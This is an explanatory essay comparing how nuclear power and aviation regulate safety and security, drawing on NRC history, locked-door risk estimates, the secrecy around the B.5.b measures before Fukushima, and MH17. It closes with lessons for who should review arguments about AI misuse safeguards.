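# Separate Safety and Security Regulators in Nuclear Power and Aviation, and What They Suggest for Reviewing AI Misuse Risk

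## What are safety, security and safeguards, and who regulates them?

In nuclear power and aviation, safety means protection against harm from unintended events such as equipment failure, human error and natural hazards. Security means protection against harm from deliberate acts such as sabotage, theft and attack. A cooling pump that seizes because of a worn bearing is a safety problem, while a pump that somebody wrecks on purpose is a security problem, even though the reactor may behave the same way in both cases. Governments have mostly regulated the two separately, with different rules and reviewers, and sometimes through different agencies. Developers of advanced AI systems now have to show that people cannot easily use their systems to do serious harm, and it is not obvious whether a safety reviewer or a security reviewer should judge whether they have done so.

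### Accidents, attacks and diversion

The nuclear definitions come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), an IAEA report by its expert advisory panel, the International Nuclear Safety Group, gives both. Nuclear safety covers achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences. Nuclear security covers preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts.

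Safety and security serve the same end, which at a power plant is to prevent a large release of radioactive material. The panel presumed that the acceptable risk is the same whether an accident or an attack starts the release. Much of a plant serves both purposes. The containment building holds radioactivity in after an accident and shields the reactor from an assault. Designers install duplicate safety equipment so that one failure cannot disable a safety function, which also means a saboteur has to hit several targets. Other measures help one purpose but hinder the other. For example, a barrier that slows intruders can also slow the fire brigade. A safety-security interface is any point where a safety measure affects security, or a security measure affects safety, for better or worse.

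Nuclear safeguards are measures to detect whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors rely on seals and surveillance systems, which may happen to reveal a theft but do little to stop one. The IAEA panel did not cover safeguards because they rarely interfere with safety at a power plant. The main security concern at power plants is sabotage. Theft is a minor concern, except at plants that use fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium.

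American documents use the word "safeguards" differently from the IAEA's. *Safeguards*, a glossary entry from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator, gives two meanings, physical protection (including guards) and the IAEA's checks on peaceful use. In *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, from the eCFR's online text of the American regulation on guarding nuclear material and plants, "safeguards systems" are defences against sabotage and theft. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, however, is a safety committee. AI developers and researchers use the word in another sense. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to protections that a developer puts on an AI system. A misuse safeguard, in this sense, is a measure that stops people from using an AI system to cause harm, such as a refusal, a content filter or account monitoring.

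### How the two kinds of review differ

Safety analysts start from events that nobody intends, such as earthquakes, pipe breaks, power losses and mistakes in following procedures. For many of these, analysts can use past records to estimate how often they happen. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plant loses its grid connection once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all power is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

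Suppose an attacker cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. Multiplying the separate failure probabilities is no longer valid, because one person's plan has caused all three failures. It is also hard to estimate how often such a plan will occur, since attackers watch the defences and adapt. Safety analysts have to consider shared causes too, such as a flood that disables both generators, but a flood doesn't adapt to the defences. The IAEA panel found that security specialists therefore usually work deterministically, by fixing a scenario and asking whether the defence holds. Safety reviews also rely on deterministic methods and use probabilities to complement them, so the difference is one of degree. In the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), two of the agency's advisory groups noted that parts of probabilistic assessment were becoming useful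 in security.

Each discipline needs an agreed limit on what a plant must withstand. For safety, that limit is the design basis accident, which the operator derives and the regulator reviews. The operator must then show, on deliberately conservative assumptions, that the accident would have no unacceptable radiological impact inside or outside the facility. Designers must also consider some more severe accidents, using best estimates instead of conservative assumptions, and keep any release within set limits. For accidents beyond these, the government or other organisations may have to help with the emergency off site.

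The counterpart in security is the design basis threat, which is the state's description of the attacker that a nuclear operator must be able to defend against. According to the IAEA advisers, it includes the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, what they know, and whether they have help from inside. The state writes the description because it has intelligence that operators do not see. The state also sends reinforcements if a stronger force attacks, so the design basis threat marks where the operator's duty may end and the government's begins. By setting that boundary, the state also decides, at least implicitly, how much risk of attack society will leave with the plant.

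In safety, the operator proposes which accidents to plan for and the regulator checks the proposal, while in security the government specifies the adversary the operator must defend against. The two analyses still depend on each other. An attack within the design basis threat can cause a design basis accident or something worse. Security planners also need safety experts to identify the equipment whose destruction would lead to a radioactive release before they can decide which rooms to defend most heavily.

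The American design basis threat shows how specific such a description can be. It has been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979, and plants must defend against it "with high assurance". The eCFR text describes well-trained attackers, "willing to kill or be killed", who may strike at several entry points at once. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. An insider may open doors for them, disable alarms or join the fighting. The threat also includes vehicle bombs by land and water, and a cyber attack. It does not include an attack from the air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations* when the NRC revised the rule in 2007. The public text does not give the number of attackers.

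The NRC checks these defences partly by staging mock attacks (force-on-force exercises). Inspectors have run them at power plants since 1991, using scenarios within the design basis threat. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Plant operators will then run the drills while NRC staff observe. The NRC (2026) expects its revised security inspections as a whole to need about half the resources they took before. Having operators run the drills brings American security review closer to safety review, where the operator produces the demonstration and the regulator examines it. It is unclear whether operators will attack their own plants as inventively as outsiders would.

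Safety and security differ most sharply in how they handle information. Safety improves when people share their mistakes. If a valve sticks at one plant, every other plant with that valve should hear about it. Security staff restrict what they know to a small group who need it, because an attacker could use a description of a weakness to exploit it. The IAEA panel allowed for exceptions on both sides. The public may need some general security information, and operators may have to withhold a detailed safety analysis that shows how serious damage could occur. Security personnel, unlike most safety personnel, often come from the police or the military, which reinforces these habits.

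The IAEA advisers concluded in 2023 that secrecy also makes security itself less effective, because security specialists share too little and people understand the threat less well as a result. They also said that security rules are typically more prescriptive than safety rules and written without public consultation. American practice only partly fits that description. The NRC let the public take part when it revised the design basis threat. In June 2026 it proposed to replace many prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones, which set the required result and let the operator choose the method.

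### Merged and split regulators

Although safety and security work in different ways, some countries make one agency responsible for both in nuclear power. The IAEA advisers named Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries with such a merged regulator, and Australia and France as countries with split regulators, one for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. They also observed that the number of single national regulators was growing. The IAEA panel had already reported in 2010 that many countries saw advantages in the merged form. The panel considered it essential that separate regulators have some mechanism for consulting each other, so that one regulator's rules don't undermine the other's.

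A merged regulator still depends on intelligence agencies to describe the threat and on the police or the army to fight a strong attacker. It can also keep its safety and security reviewers apart. The United States has one nuclear regulator, the NRC, but its senior safety advisers do not review security. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that the NRC published in November 2026 for these advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews safety despite its name. The notice excludes threat assessment, physical security and force-on-force assessments from the committee's reviews, and classes them among matters unrelated or merely tangential to a facility's safety. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

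American aviation separates safety and security more clearly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and oversees airlines' operations. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), now part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens passengers and baggage and sets security requirements for airports and airlines. Congress created the TSA in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Until then, the FAA had also regulated aviation security, and airlines had been responsible for screening, usually through contractors. American aviation moved from a single regulator to separate ones, the opposite of the nuclear trend that the IAEA's advisers described.

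International aviation rules cover safety and security in separate documents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes its standards as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Annex 8 covers airworthiness, Annex 19 covers safety management, and Annex 17 covers security. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft. National authorities apply a separate European law on airport and airline security, and the European Commission inspects how they apply it. EASA has a supporting role where safety and security overlap, for example in protecting aircraft systems from hackers.

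### Safety cases and misuse arguments

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system is assumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. The method spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that firms could follow every design rule without considering whether the whole system was safe. Critics of safety cases argue that a poor one gives false assurance and is hard to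 review well. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

A misuse argument is the part of an AI safety case that claims deliberate misuse of the system poses an acceptably low risk. The two main ways to make it are to argue that the system is not capable enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe, or that it is capable enough but has misuse safeguards that will hold. The format comes from safety engineering and fits poorly in several places when the threat is an intelligent adversary. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Nuclear security specialists have found such figures hard to produce even for a fenced site with armed guards. The developer in the sketch also writes its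 own assumptions about how people will use the system, whereas a nuclear operator would receive a description of the attacker from the state.

The evidence might include a report from outside testers whom the developer has invited to attack the system. A good report records which attacks worked. Other developers could learn from it, as nuclear plant operators learn from stuck valves at other plants, but it could also help someone repeat the attacks. Whoever reviews the argument needs to see the report in enough detail to judge it, and to know enough about real attackers to notice what the testers didn't try. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether the reviewer should be a team inside the company, an independent auditor or a regulator. A regulator that reviews the argument might also make the decision.

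## How can security measures make a nuclear plant less safe?

Much of a nuclear plant's security consists of barriers that also slow down its own staff. American plants keep the equipment that matters most for safety in locked, alarmed rooms called vital areas, which are inside a fenced protected area. Anyone who needs to reach this equipment must therefore pass at least two barriers. The delay hardly matters on an ordinary day, but in an emergency an operator may have to leave the control room to open a valve by hand, and each locked door leaves less time to prevent damage to the core.

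### Doors, escape routes and firing positions

Locked doors and barriers also slow firefighters entering and staff leaving. The IAEA panel described two further conflicts that arise during an attack. Guards may close off a part of the plant that operators need to enter for safety reasons. The guards' firing positions may also put safety equipment in the field of fire, so the guards could damage it or prevent operators from reaching it.

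Electronic locks can also keep operators out of vital areas. A plant manager described an example to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which included it in *Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* (1983). The computer that controlled the doors tracked which vital area each operator was in and would not admit him to another until he had used his card to leave. An operator who rushed out of the control room without using his card could not enter any other vital area or get back into the control room.

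An accident can also make locks fail. In December 1986, a large water pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia. Steam and water soaked a card reader about 50 feet away, and key cards stopped opening doors. One operator was temporarily stuck in a stairway. According to the NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*, staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there, and the plant later installed override switches.

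The locks were meant to limit sabotage by plant employees. Between 1980 and mid-1982 the NRC counted 11 incidents that may have been deliberate acts against equipment in vital areas, and employees had apparently committed all of them. GAO's examples include cut cables, closed valves on an emergency water system and tampering with a backup generator. Dividing the equipment among many locked rooms limits what one disloyal employee can reach, but it also gives operators more doors to open. *Re-examination of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements Associated with the Internal Threat* (Taylor, 1992) recounts that NRC staff considered stricter measures in the 1970s. These included requiring at least two people in any occupied vital area and admitting each employee only at set times during a shift, but the NRC adopted neither.

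Many measures serve both safety and security, as the containment building and duplicate equipment do. Putting duplicate pumps in separate rooms with controlled access makes a fire, flood or saboteur less likely to disable them all. Locked doors keep untrained workers away from radiation, and entry records help show who is inside during an evacuation. Checks on employees can also catch people who are unfit for the job but not malicious. GAO reported that one plant under construction fired a weld inspector for using drugs. A second inspection of 187 welds the inspector had checked found some defective.

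### The 1982 committee

In 1982 Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, visited the San Onofre plant in California and found the security so cumbersome that he wondered whether it affected safety. The NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, had formed a similar impression at two other plants. In a memo attached to Burnett (1982), *Safety/Safeguards Review Committee*, Palladino asked the staff which security requirements might harm safety and what could replace them without weakening security overall. He added that the commissioners did not think plants had too much protection.

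Inspectors in one of the NRC's regional offices had already raised the same concern. Their task force studied a single plant in March 1982 and found that the NRC did not inspect plants to make sure that security measures left emergency crews free to act. The agency also did not require guards to train for operational emergencies.

In October 1982 the NRC appointed a five-member committee, which reported in February 1983. The committee found no clear operational safety problem caused by the security requirements, but it found a potential for harm that varied from plant to plant. In many cases it traced this potential to a plant's own decisions rather than to the regulations. Plants had not coordinated their security, operating and emergency plans well enough, and the NRC had not required them to check that the plans were compatible. GAO's auditors, who visited three plants, considered the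 committee's findings consistent with their own.

These conflicts arose under a single regulator, the NRC, which wrote both the safety and security rules and approved and inspected the plants' security plans. Separate regulators therefore cannot be their only cause. However, the NRC did handle security and reactor safety in separate offices, and Burnett's draft charter proposed a co-chair from each. The committee's findings also suggest that much of the trouble began inside the plants, where changing the regulator would not automatically make the security manager talk to the operators.

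The NRC changed its rules in August 1986, four months before the pipe burst at Surry. Plants could now suspend security measures in an emergency if a senior licensed operator approved. They also had to design their access systems for rapid entry and exit and periodically review their security plans for effects on safety.

### How much risk do locked doors add?

The committee's work also led to Generic Issue 81, an NRC review of locked doors and barriers at all American plants. The staff dropped the issue in 1984, then reopened it because of Surry and tried to estimate the risk.

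In their analysis, a locked door contributes to a core melt only if three things go wrong together. The card reader has to fail, the operator must have no key or other override, and breaking through must take too long. The staff put the chance of a card-reader failure at 0.01, because one had failed in 138 incidents in which fire-protection systems had gone off. They assumed another 0.01 for a missing or broken override. For the break-in, they supposed that the operator had to get through three doors. Finding tools would take up to 5 minutes and each door up to 6, so the slowest attempt would take 23 minutes. They estimated the chance of being too late at between 0.01 and 0.12, depending on the accident. For the worst case, the result is

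0.01 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000.

The staff then tested how the overall risk would change if operators failed more often. They started from an estimate of 14.08 core melts per million years of operation for pressurised-water reactors. Adding 0.0001 to the chance of operator failure, about eight times the worst-case figure above, raised the estimate to 14.11. Adding 0.1, which they considered unrealistic, raised it to about 50.

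With limited exceptions, the NRC could require an improvement of this kind only if it prevented at least 10 core melts per million reactor-years. Changing the locked doors would have prevented far fewer, and the staff estimated that evaluating and modifying them would cost about $1.1 million per plant. The staff gave the issue low priority in 1992. In 2010 they reviewed it again, confirmed that existing rules guaranteed prompt access in emergencies, and dropped it.

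The multiplication treats the failures as independent, which is questionable after Surry, where the burst pipe both caused the emergency and disabled the card reader. If the reader is certain to fail, the worst-case chance becomes 0.01 × 0.12, or 0.0012. On the staff's figures, that adds roughly 0.4 core melts per million reactor-years, which is still a small risk. If the override is also certain to fail, the chance rises to 0.12, which is worse than the case the staff called unrealistic. The low risk estimate therefore depends heavily on somebody having a working key. This was a reasonable assumption, because almost all plants had installed mechanical overrides by the time of the analysis.

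The estimate considers only accidents, so it does not cover an attack in which guards have closed the route or intruders have taken the keys. The staff also excluded non-radiological dangers to workers, such as being trapped in a stairway, because these were outside the NRC's authority.

### Protection against insiders

In 1991 the commissioners asked whether the rules against insider sabotage made it harder to run a plant safely. Taylor, the NRC's senior staff official, replied in August 1992 that the rules, as plants then applied them, did not reduce safety. Since 1986, NRC teams had reviewed 50 sites. At each one they interviewed the security manager, a shift manager and an equipment operator, and walked through the plant to see whether staff could reach the safety equipment quickly. They also checked whether the guards' radios would interfere with plant operations. They found potential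 safety problems at two sites, and the operators corrected them.

That is fairly good evidence that locked doors were not a widespread problem. But interviews and walk-throughs are less likely to reveal what happens when a corridor fills with steam, and Taylor's staff acknowledged that a steam release could disable the locks. They also thought that having many separate vital areas could delay a plant's operators, but judged the effect small.

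Some of the security rules added little security. For example, plants had to search their guards for weapons each time the guards re-entered the protected area, even though they were already carrying guns. The staff recommended changing this and several other requirements, and estimated that a typical site could manage with three to five fewer security staff.

### The rule on safety-security conflicts

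After the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen security. Plants added patrols, guard posts and physical barriers and further restricted access, according to NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2006). The orders also led plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, through what became known as the "B.5.b" measures. Each new barrier or guard post could create another conflict with safety.

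Two campaign groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, raised the opposite problem. Their petition, PRM-50-80, asked the NRC to regulate plant changes that could weaken protection against sabotage. For example, an engineer might reroute a pipe for good safety reasons but leave it where an intruder could easily reach it. The NRC granted part of the petition in November 2005 and proposed a new regulation, 10 CFR 73.58, to deal with the rest. The regulation covers both plant changes that weaken security and security measures that make the plant less safe. The NRC adopted its new package of security rules in March 2009, in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

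NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* requires an operator to "assess and manage" possible adverse effects on safety and security, including the site's emergency plan, before it changes the plant's configuration, its conditions or its security. The requirement also covers temporary and unplanned work. FindLaw's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* lists maintenance, new procedures, different guard assignments and access restrictions among the changes to be assessed. If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to compensate for the problem or reduce it.

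The regulation closes the gap that the 1982 committee found, since plants must now compare their plans before acting on them. But it doesn't prescribe a method or explicitly require safety and security specialists to do the assessment together. A plant could satisfy the wording with two separate reviews and still miss a problem that neither specialist would notice alone.

These assessments may soon matter more, because the NRC's June 2026 proposal would give operators more freedom to choose their security measures. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences. The proposal could improve safety, since operators might remove barriers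 that get in the way. It could also reduce safety, since operators would make more of the site-specific decisions that the 1982 committee had blamed for many potential conflicts.

### What European regulators found

European regulators have identified many of the same problems. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) set up a task force of safety and security experts, which listed 13 areas of overlap in *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019). One area is fire, when safety staff want everyone to be able to leave quickly, while security staff want to control who passes through each door. The task force asked plants to find designs that allow both.

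The task force also considered whether a door should stay locked when its electric control fails. Staying locked is better for security, but the task force accepted this only where it would not impair safety, and suggested a mechanical backup. During an emergency, staff may need to evacuate while emergency crews need to get in quickly. It may also be unclear at first whether the cause is an accident or an attack, so the task force advised plants to prepare a response that works for either until they know.

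Plant modifications were another concern, because changing one system can impair another that seems unrelated. WENRA's experts wanted safety and security staff to work together at every stage of a modification. They compiled their list from regulations, standards and operating experience, but gave no figures for how often these conflicts occur. Their report is better evidence that the problems are widely recognised than that they are common or severe.

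### A valve behind a new door

A hypothetical example shows how two competent reviews can miss a problem. Suppose a cooling system fails and an operator has 20 minutes to open a valve by hand. Diagnosing the fault takes 4 minutes, walking to the valve takes 6 and turning it takes 3, so the job takes 13 minutes. A proposed locked door in front of the valve would add 2 minutes for using the card reader and confirming entry with the guards.

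The safety specialist calculates a new total of 15 minutes, which leaves 5 to spare. She may also adjust the plant's risk model. Suppose the plant needs the valve once in 1,000 years, and the delay raises the operator's chance of failing from 1% to 1.5%. Expected failures then rise from 10 to 15 per million years. She might accept that increase in return for better security.

The security specialist compares how quickly attackers could wreck the valve with how quickly guards could get there. Without the door, attackers could reach the valve and wreck it 5 minutes after setting off the alarm, but the guards need 6 minutes to arrive. The door delays the attackers by 2 minutes, so the guards would arrive with a minute to spare, and he approves the door.

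Both calculations are correct as long as the card reader works. But if the cooling failed because the plant lost power, the reader may have lost power too. Suppose the only spare key is at a guard post, and fetching it and opening the door takes 8 minutes.

| Step (minutes) | No door | Door working | Reader dead, key at guard post | Reader dead, key in control room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnose the fault | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
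| Walk to the valve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Get through the door | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Turn the valve | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (limit: 20)** | **13** | **15** | **21** | **15** |

If an accident cuts the power, an operator who has to fetch the key from the guard post will arrive too late. The safety specialist knew which accidents cut the power, but only the security specialist knew where the guards kept the key, so they would have to share what they knew to see the problem. They could then solve it by keeping a key in the control room.

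An attack elsewhere in the plant could cause a different failure. Attackers might destroy the pump that normally does the cooling, leaving the plant dependent on the valve. If the guards then order everyone to stay put for 15 minutes, the operator will miss the deadline even though nobody has touched the valve. The NRC allowed for this in its 2006 proposal by defining a "target set" as a combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious core damage. Attackers can therefore succeed by stopping an operator from doing a job, and a locked door may help them. A spare key won't solve this problem, because the guards also need a plan for escorting the operator to the valve, so somebody has to tell them which valve it is and how long they have.

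## What happens when security information does not reach the people responsible for safety?

The two specialists in the valve example could have found the problem by talking to each other. But if the missing fact is an official secret, the law may forbid that conversation, and the safety specialist may not know there is anything to ask about. Something similar happened before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator had heard about American emergency measures against terrorist attacks but did not tell the company that ran the plant, although several of those measures would also have been useful after a tsunami.

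### What the B.5.b measures required

The B.5.b measures are named after a section of an order that the NRC issued in February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks. The order required every plant to prepare ways to cool the reactor core and spent fuel, and to keep the containment working, after losing large areas to fires and explosions "from any cause", including aircraft crashes beyond the plant's design basis. The text appears in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study from the US National Academies.

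Plant operators wrote the detailed guidance through their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. They assumed that the plant had lost both alternating current (AC), which runs the large pumps, and direct current (DC), which comes from batteries and runs instruments and valve controls. They also assumed nobody could get into the control room.

Losing all power is dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs a steady supply of water. A fire engine can pump water in, but only when the pressure inside the reactor is low. Operators must first release steam from the reactor into the containment, and may then have to vent the containment before pressure damages it. The valves for these steps normally need electricity or compressed air.

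For boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, the B.5.b measures covered most of this sequence. They included portable DC supplies for lowering the reactor's pressure, portable pumps for injecting water, and a way to open the containment vents by hand. Operators also had to be able to run some built-in cooling systems manually. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself* reports that the 2006 guidance required plants to have portable batteries, containers of compressed air, written procedures and trained staff. Other measures, such as portable sprays, had less to do with electricity.

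The NRC treated the order as Safeguards Information (SGI), the US legal category for unclassified but restricted details of how nuclear plants are protected. In March 2009 it published the basic requirement, in the same set of rules as the regulation on safety-security conflicts. More details became public after the Fukushima accident.

### The briefings in 2006 and 2008

Japan's regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In January 2012 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed that NISA officials had visited the NRC in 2006 and 2008 and received detailed briefings on B.5.b. They had not told the power companies or the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a body in the Cabinet Office.

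NISA confirmed the visits and blamed the conditions attached to them. Tatsuya Taguchi, of the agency's safety technology department, said in The Japan Times that the Americans had barred the visitors from taking notes and from discussing the briefings with outsiders, including the utilities. He said the Americans also handed over no documents and did not let the visitors read the guideline itself, and that NISA followed these instructions.

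Former NISA officials gave Asahi Shimbun a different explanation. They said that after the visits the agency had looked at ways to apply the measures in Japan, but told no one because it did not consider a total power failure an imminent threat. Taguchi himself thought a terrorist attack with an aircraft was highly unlikely in Japan.

### Would the measures have limited the accident?

Several Japanese officials thought the measures could have helped. An official of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, told Asahi Shimbun that a fully prepared staff would not have had to begin by discussing how to open the vent valves. An official of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission said the measures could have stopped the accident from getting worse. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation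 Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had put them in place.

The slow venting of Unit 1 is the main evidence for this view. At 12:06 am on 12 March, the plant's director, Masao Yoshida, ordered his staff to prepare to vent. They opened the valves at about 2:30 pm, and a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building an hour later. The staff had worked by flashlight, amid rising radiation, from a manual with sections of its diagrams missing. They would probably have been faster with a battery, a bottle of compressed air and a procedure they had practised.

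Faster venting would not have saved Unit 1's core, however. By TEPCO's own analysis, the core began to suffer damage at about 6:50 pm on 11 March, more than five hours before Yoshida gave his order. The commission's timeline shows how much longer the other two damaged reactors lasted:

| Reactor | Core damage began | Time after tsunami | Emergency water injection began |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Unit 1 | 6:50 pm, 11 March | 3 hours | 5:46 am, 12 March |
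| Unit 3 | 10:40 am, 13 March | 43 hours | 9:25 am, 13 March |
| Unit 2 | 7:20 pm, 14 March | 76 hours | 7:54 pm, 14 March |

Three hours leaves little time to diagnose the problem, fetch equipment and connect it. The National Research Council concluded that operators without AC or DC power have a few hours at most to prevent core damage, and that this may be too short to install backup DC power even if the equipment is on site. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool a reactor without pumps, but it stopped working when the power failed, apparently because valves inside the containment had closed. The B.5.b measures included operating such condensers by hand, so training might have helped, but it is unclear whether anyone could have got this one working in time. The Diet commission suspected that the earthquake had caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, which would have made the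 job harder.

The measures had a better chance of working at Units 2 and 3, where steam-driven systems kept cooling the reactors after the tsunami. In Unit 2 this lasted for most of three days. Staff could have used that time to set up portable power and pumps. They eventually injected water with improvised equipment, but it did not cool the cores effectively because they had trouble lowering the pressure in the reactors and venting the containments, problems the B.5.b measures dealt with directly.

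At Unit 3, the last of these systems stopped at 2:42 am on 13 March, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the government's separate inquiry, compared this with the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which the tsunami had also hit. Staff there checked that an alternative water supply worked before switching to it, and one of them called such preparation "the very natural thing to do". Working conditions were better at Daini, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that better training in ordinary emergency practice could have shortened the interruption at Unit 3 without any secret American guidance.

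The American measures might also have failed at Fukushima because the tsunami could have destroyed the portable equipment. The tsunami swept away vehicles, heavy machinery and oil tanks, and left debris that blocked movement around the site. The NRC later said the measures may have helped if the equipment had been stored out of the water's reach. Planners who want a pump to survive a plane crash would keep it away from the reactor building but would have no particular reason to put it on high ground.

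The National Research Council thought that American operators with these guidelines and equipment could arguably have prevented or delayed core damage, but that it was "not at all clear" they could have prevented it in an accident this severe. The timeline also suggests that the measures would probably not have saved Unit 1, but might have limited the damage at Units 2 and 3 if the equipment had survived. Earlier venting at Unit 1 might also have helped the other reactors, because the hydrogen explosions greatly hindered work across the site. But vents do not eliminate the risk of explosions.

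### Was secrecy the main reason?

It is also uncertain whether TEPCO would have acted on the information. Toshihiro Okuyama, one of the reporters behind the Asahi story, examined the company's decisions in *TEPCO and its governance*, written for a ten-year review of the accident. He recounts that in the spring of 2008 a TEPCO contractor calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The company's civil engineers began to plan a breakwater and a sea wall. But in July a senior manager, Sakae Muto, asked for more outside research and left the plant's design assumptions unchanged in the meantime. In 2009 the company rejected a proposal for a team from several departments to work on the problem.

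TEPCO therefore had a specific warning about its own plant, which no secrecy rule restricted, and put off acting on it. That weakens the case that a briefing on American anti-terrorism plans would have changed its mind. But batteries and air bottles would presumably have cost much less than a sea wall, and NISA could have ordered the company to buy them.

NISA was not inclined to give such an order. The Diet commission found that the agency had told operators they could ignore station blackout, the loss of all AC power, on the grounds that it was unlikely and plants had other protections. NISA then had the operators draft the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence. Mitsumasa Hirano, a professor of nuclear safety engineering, told Asahi Shimbun that NISA took it for granted that neither natural disasters nor terrorists would cause a total power failure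 in Japan, so B.5.b did not fit its way of thinking.

If NISA described the conditions accurately, its promise of silence explains why TEPCO heard nothing directly after the 2006 and 2008 visits. NISA had an interest in blaming the Americans, but one of its officials still declined to give details in 2012, citing a request from Washington, which makes the account more believable. Yet NISA could have used what it knew without breaking the promise. It could have required plants to keep batteries and practise opening vents without power, and presented this as preparation for earthquakes, without mentioning the NRC or terrorism.

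Secrecy explains even less of Japan's inaction after March 2009, when the basic American requirement became public. According to the National Research Council, the Japanese authorities did not recognise the change and never consulted the utilities about it in the two years before the accident. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second Japanese safety body, had apparently also been aware of the requirements. NISA's passivity therefore looks more important than the American conditions. Those conditions may still have contributed to it, because officials who return from a briefing without notes or documents have little to show sceptical colleagues.

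American safety planners had not made full use of the measures either. An NRC task force set up after Fukushima noted that specific regulations covered station blackout and large fires and explosions, but that industry programmes for severe accidents were voluntary. The voluntary guidelines for managing a damaged core did not account for a complete loss of AC and DC power. American plants had portable equipment for that situation because of a security order, but the industry had not included it in all of its accident plans.

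In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power caused by any severe event, using installed equipment first, then portable equipment, and finally supplies from elsewhere. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the post-Fukushima orders into a general regulation. By then, preparations that had begun as a defence against hijacked aircraft were part of ordinary reactor safety.

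### Flight MH17

Aviation had a comparable failure in 2014, although secrecy seems to have played a smaller part. On 17 July, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board, which led the accident investigation, also examined why the aircraft was flying over a war zone. The fighting had begun in April, mostly on the ground, and spread to the air by the end of that month.

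There were plenty of warnings before MH17 crashed on 17 July. DutchNews' *Buk missile brought down MH17, airspace should have been closed* (2015) reports that 16 Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down by that day. Two of the last losses, on 14 and 16 July, were especially relevant to airlines. According to a passage from the Dutch investigators' report on the aviation website Code7700, Ukrainian authorities said both aircraft had been flying at heights that only powerful weapons could reach. The weapons they named could also reach airliners at cruising altitude. The authorities announced the second loss on the day of the crash. Western intelligence services, diplomats and politicians also knew that the fighting was intensifying.

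Airlines received much less useful information from the official notices. Ukraine had closed the airspace only below 32,000 feet, and the notice gave no substantive reason. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet. According to the English text of the findings in bpb's *Abschlussbericht zur Absturzursache von Flug MH17*, 61 operators from 32 countries used the airspace over eastern Ukraine between 14 and 17 July, and 160 airliners crossed it on the day of the crash before Ukraine fully closed it.

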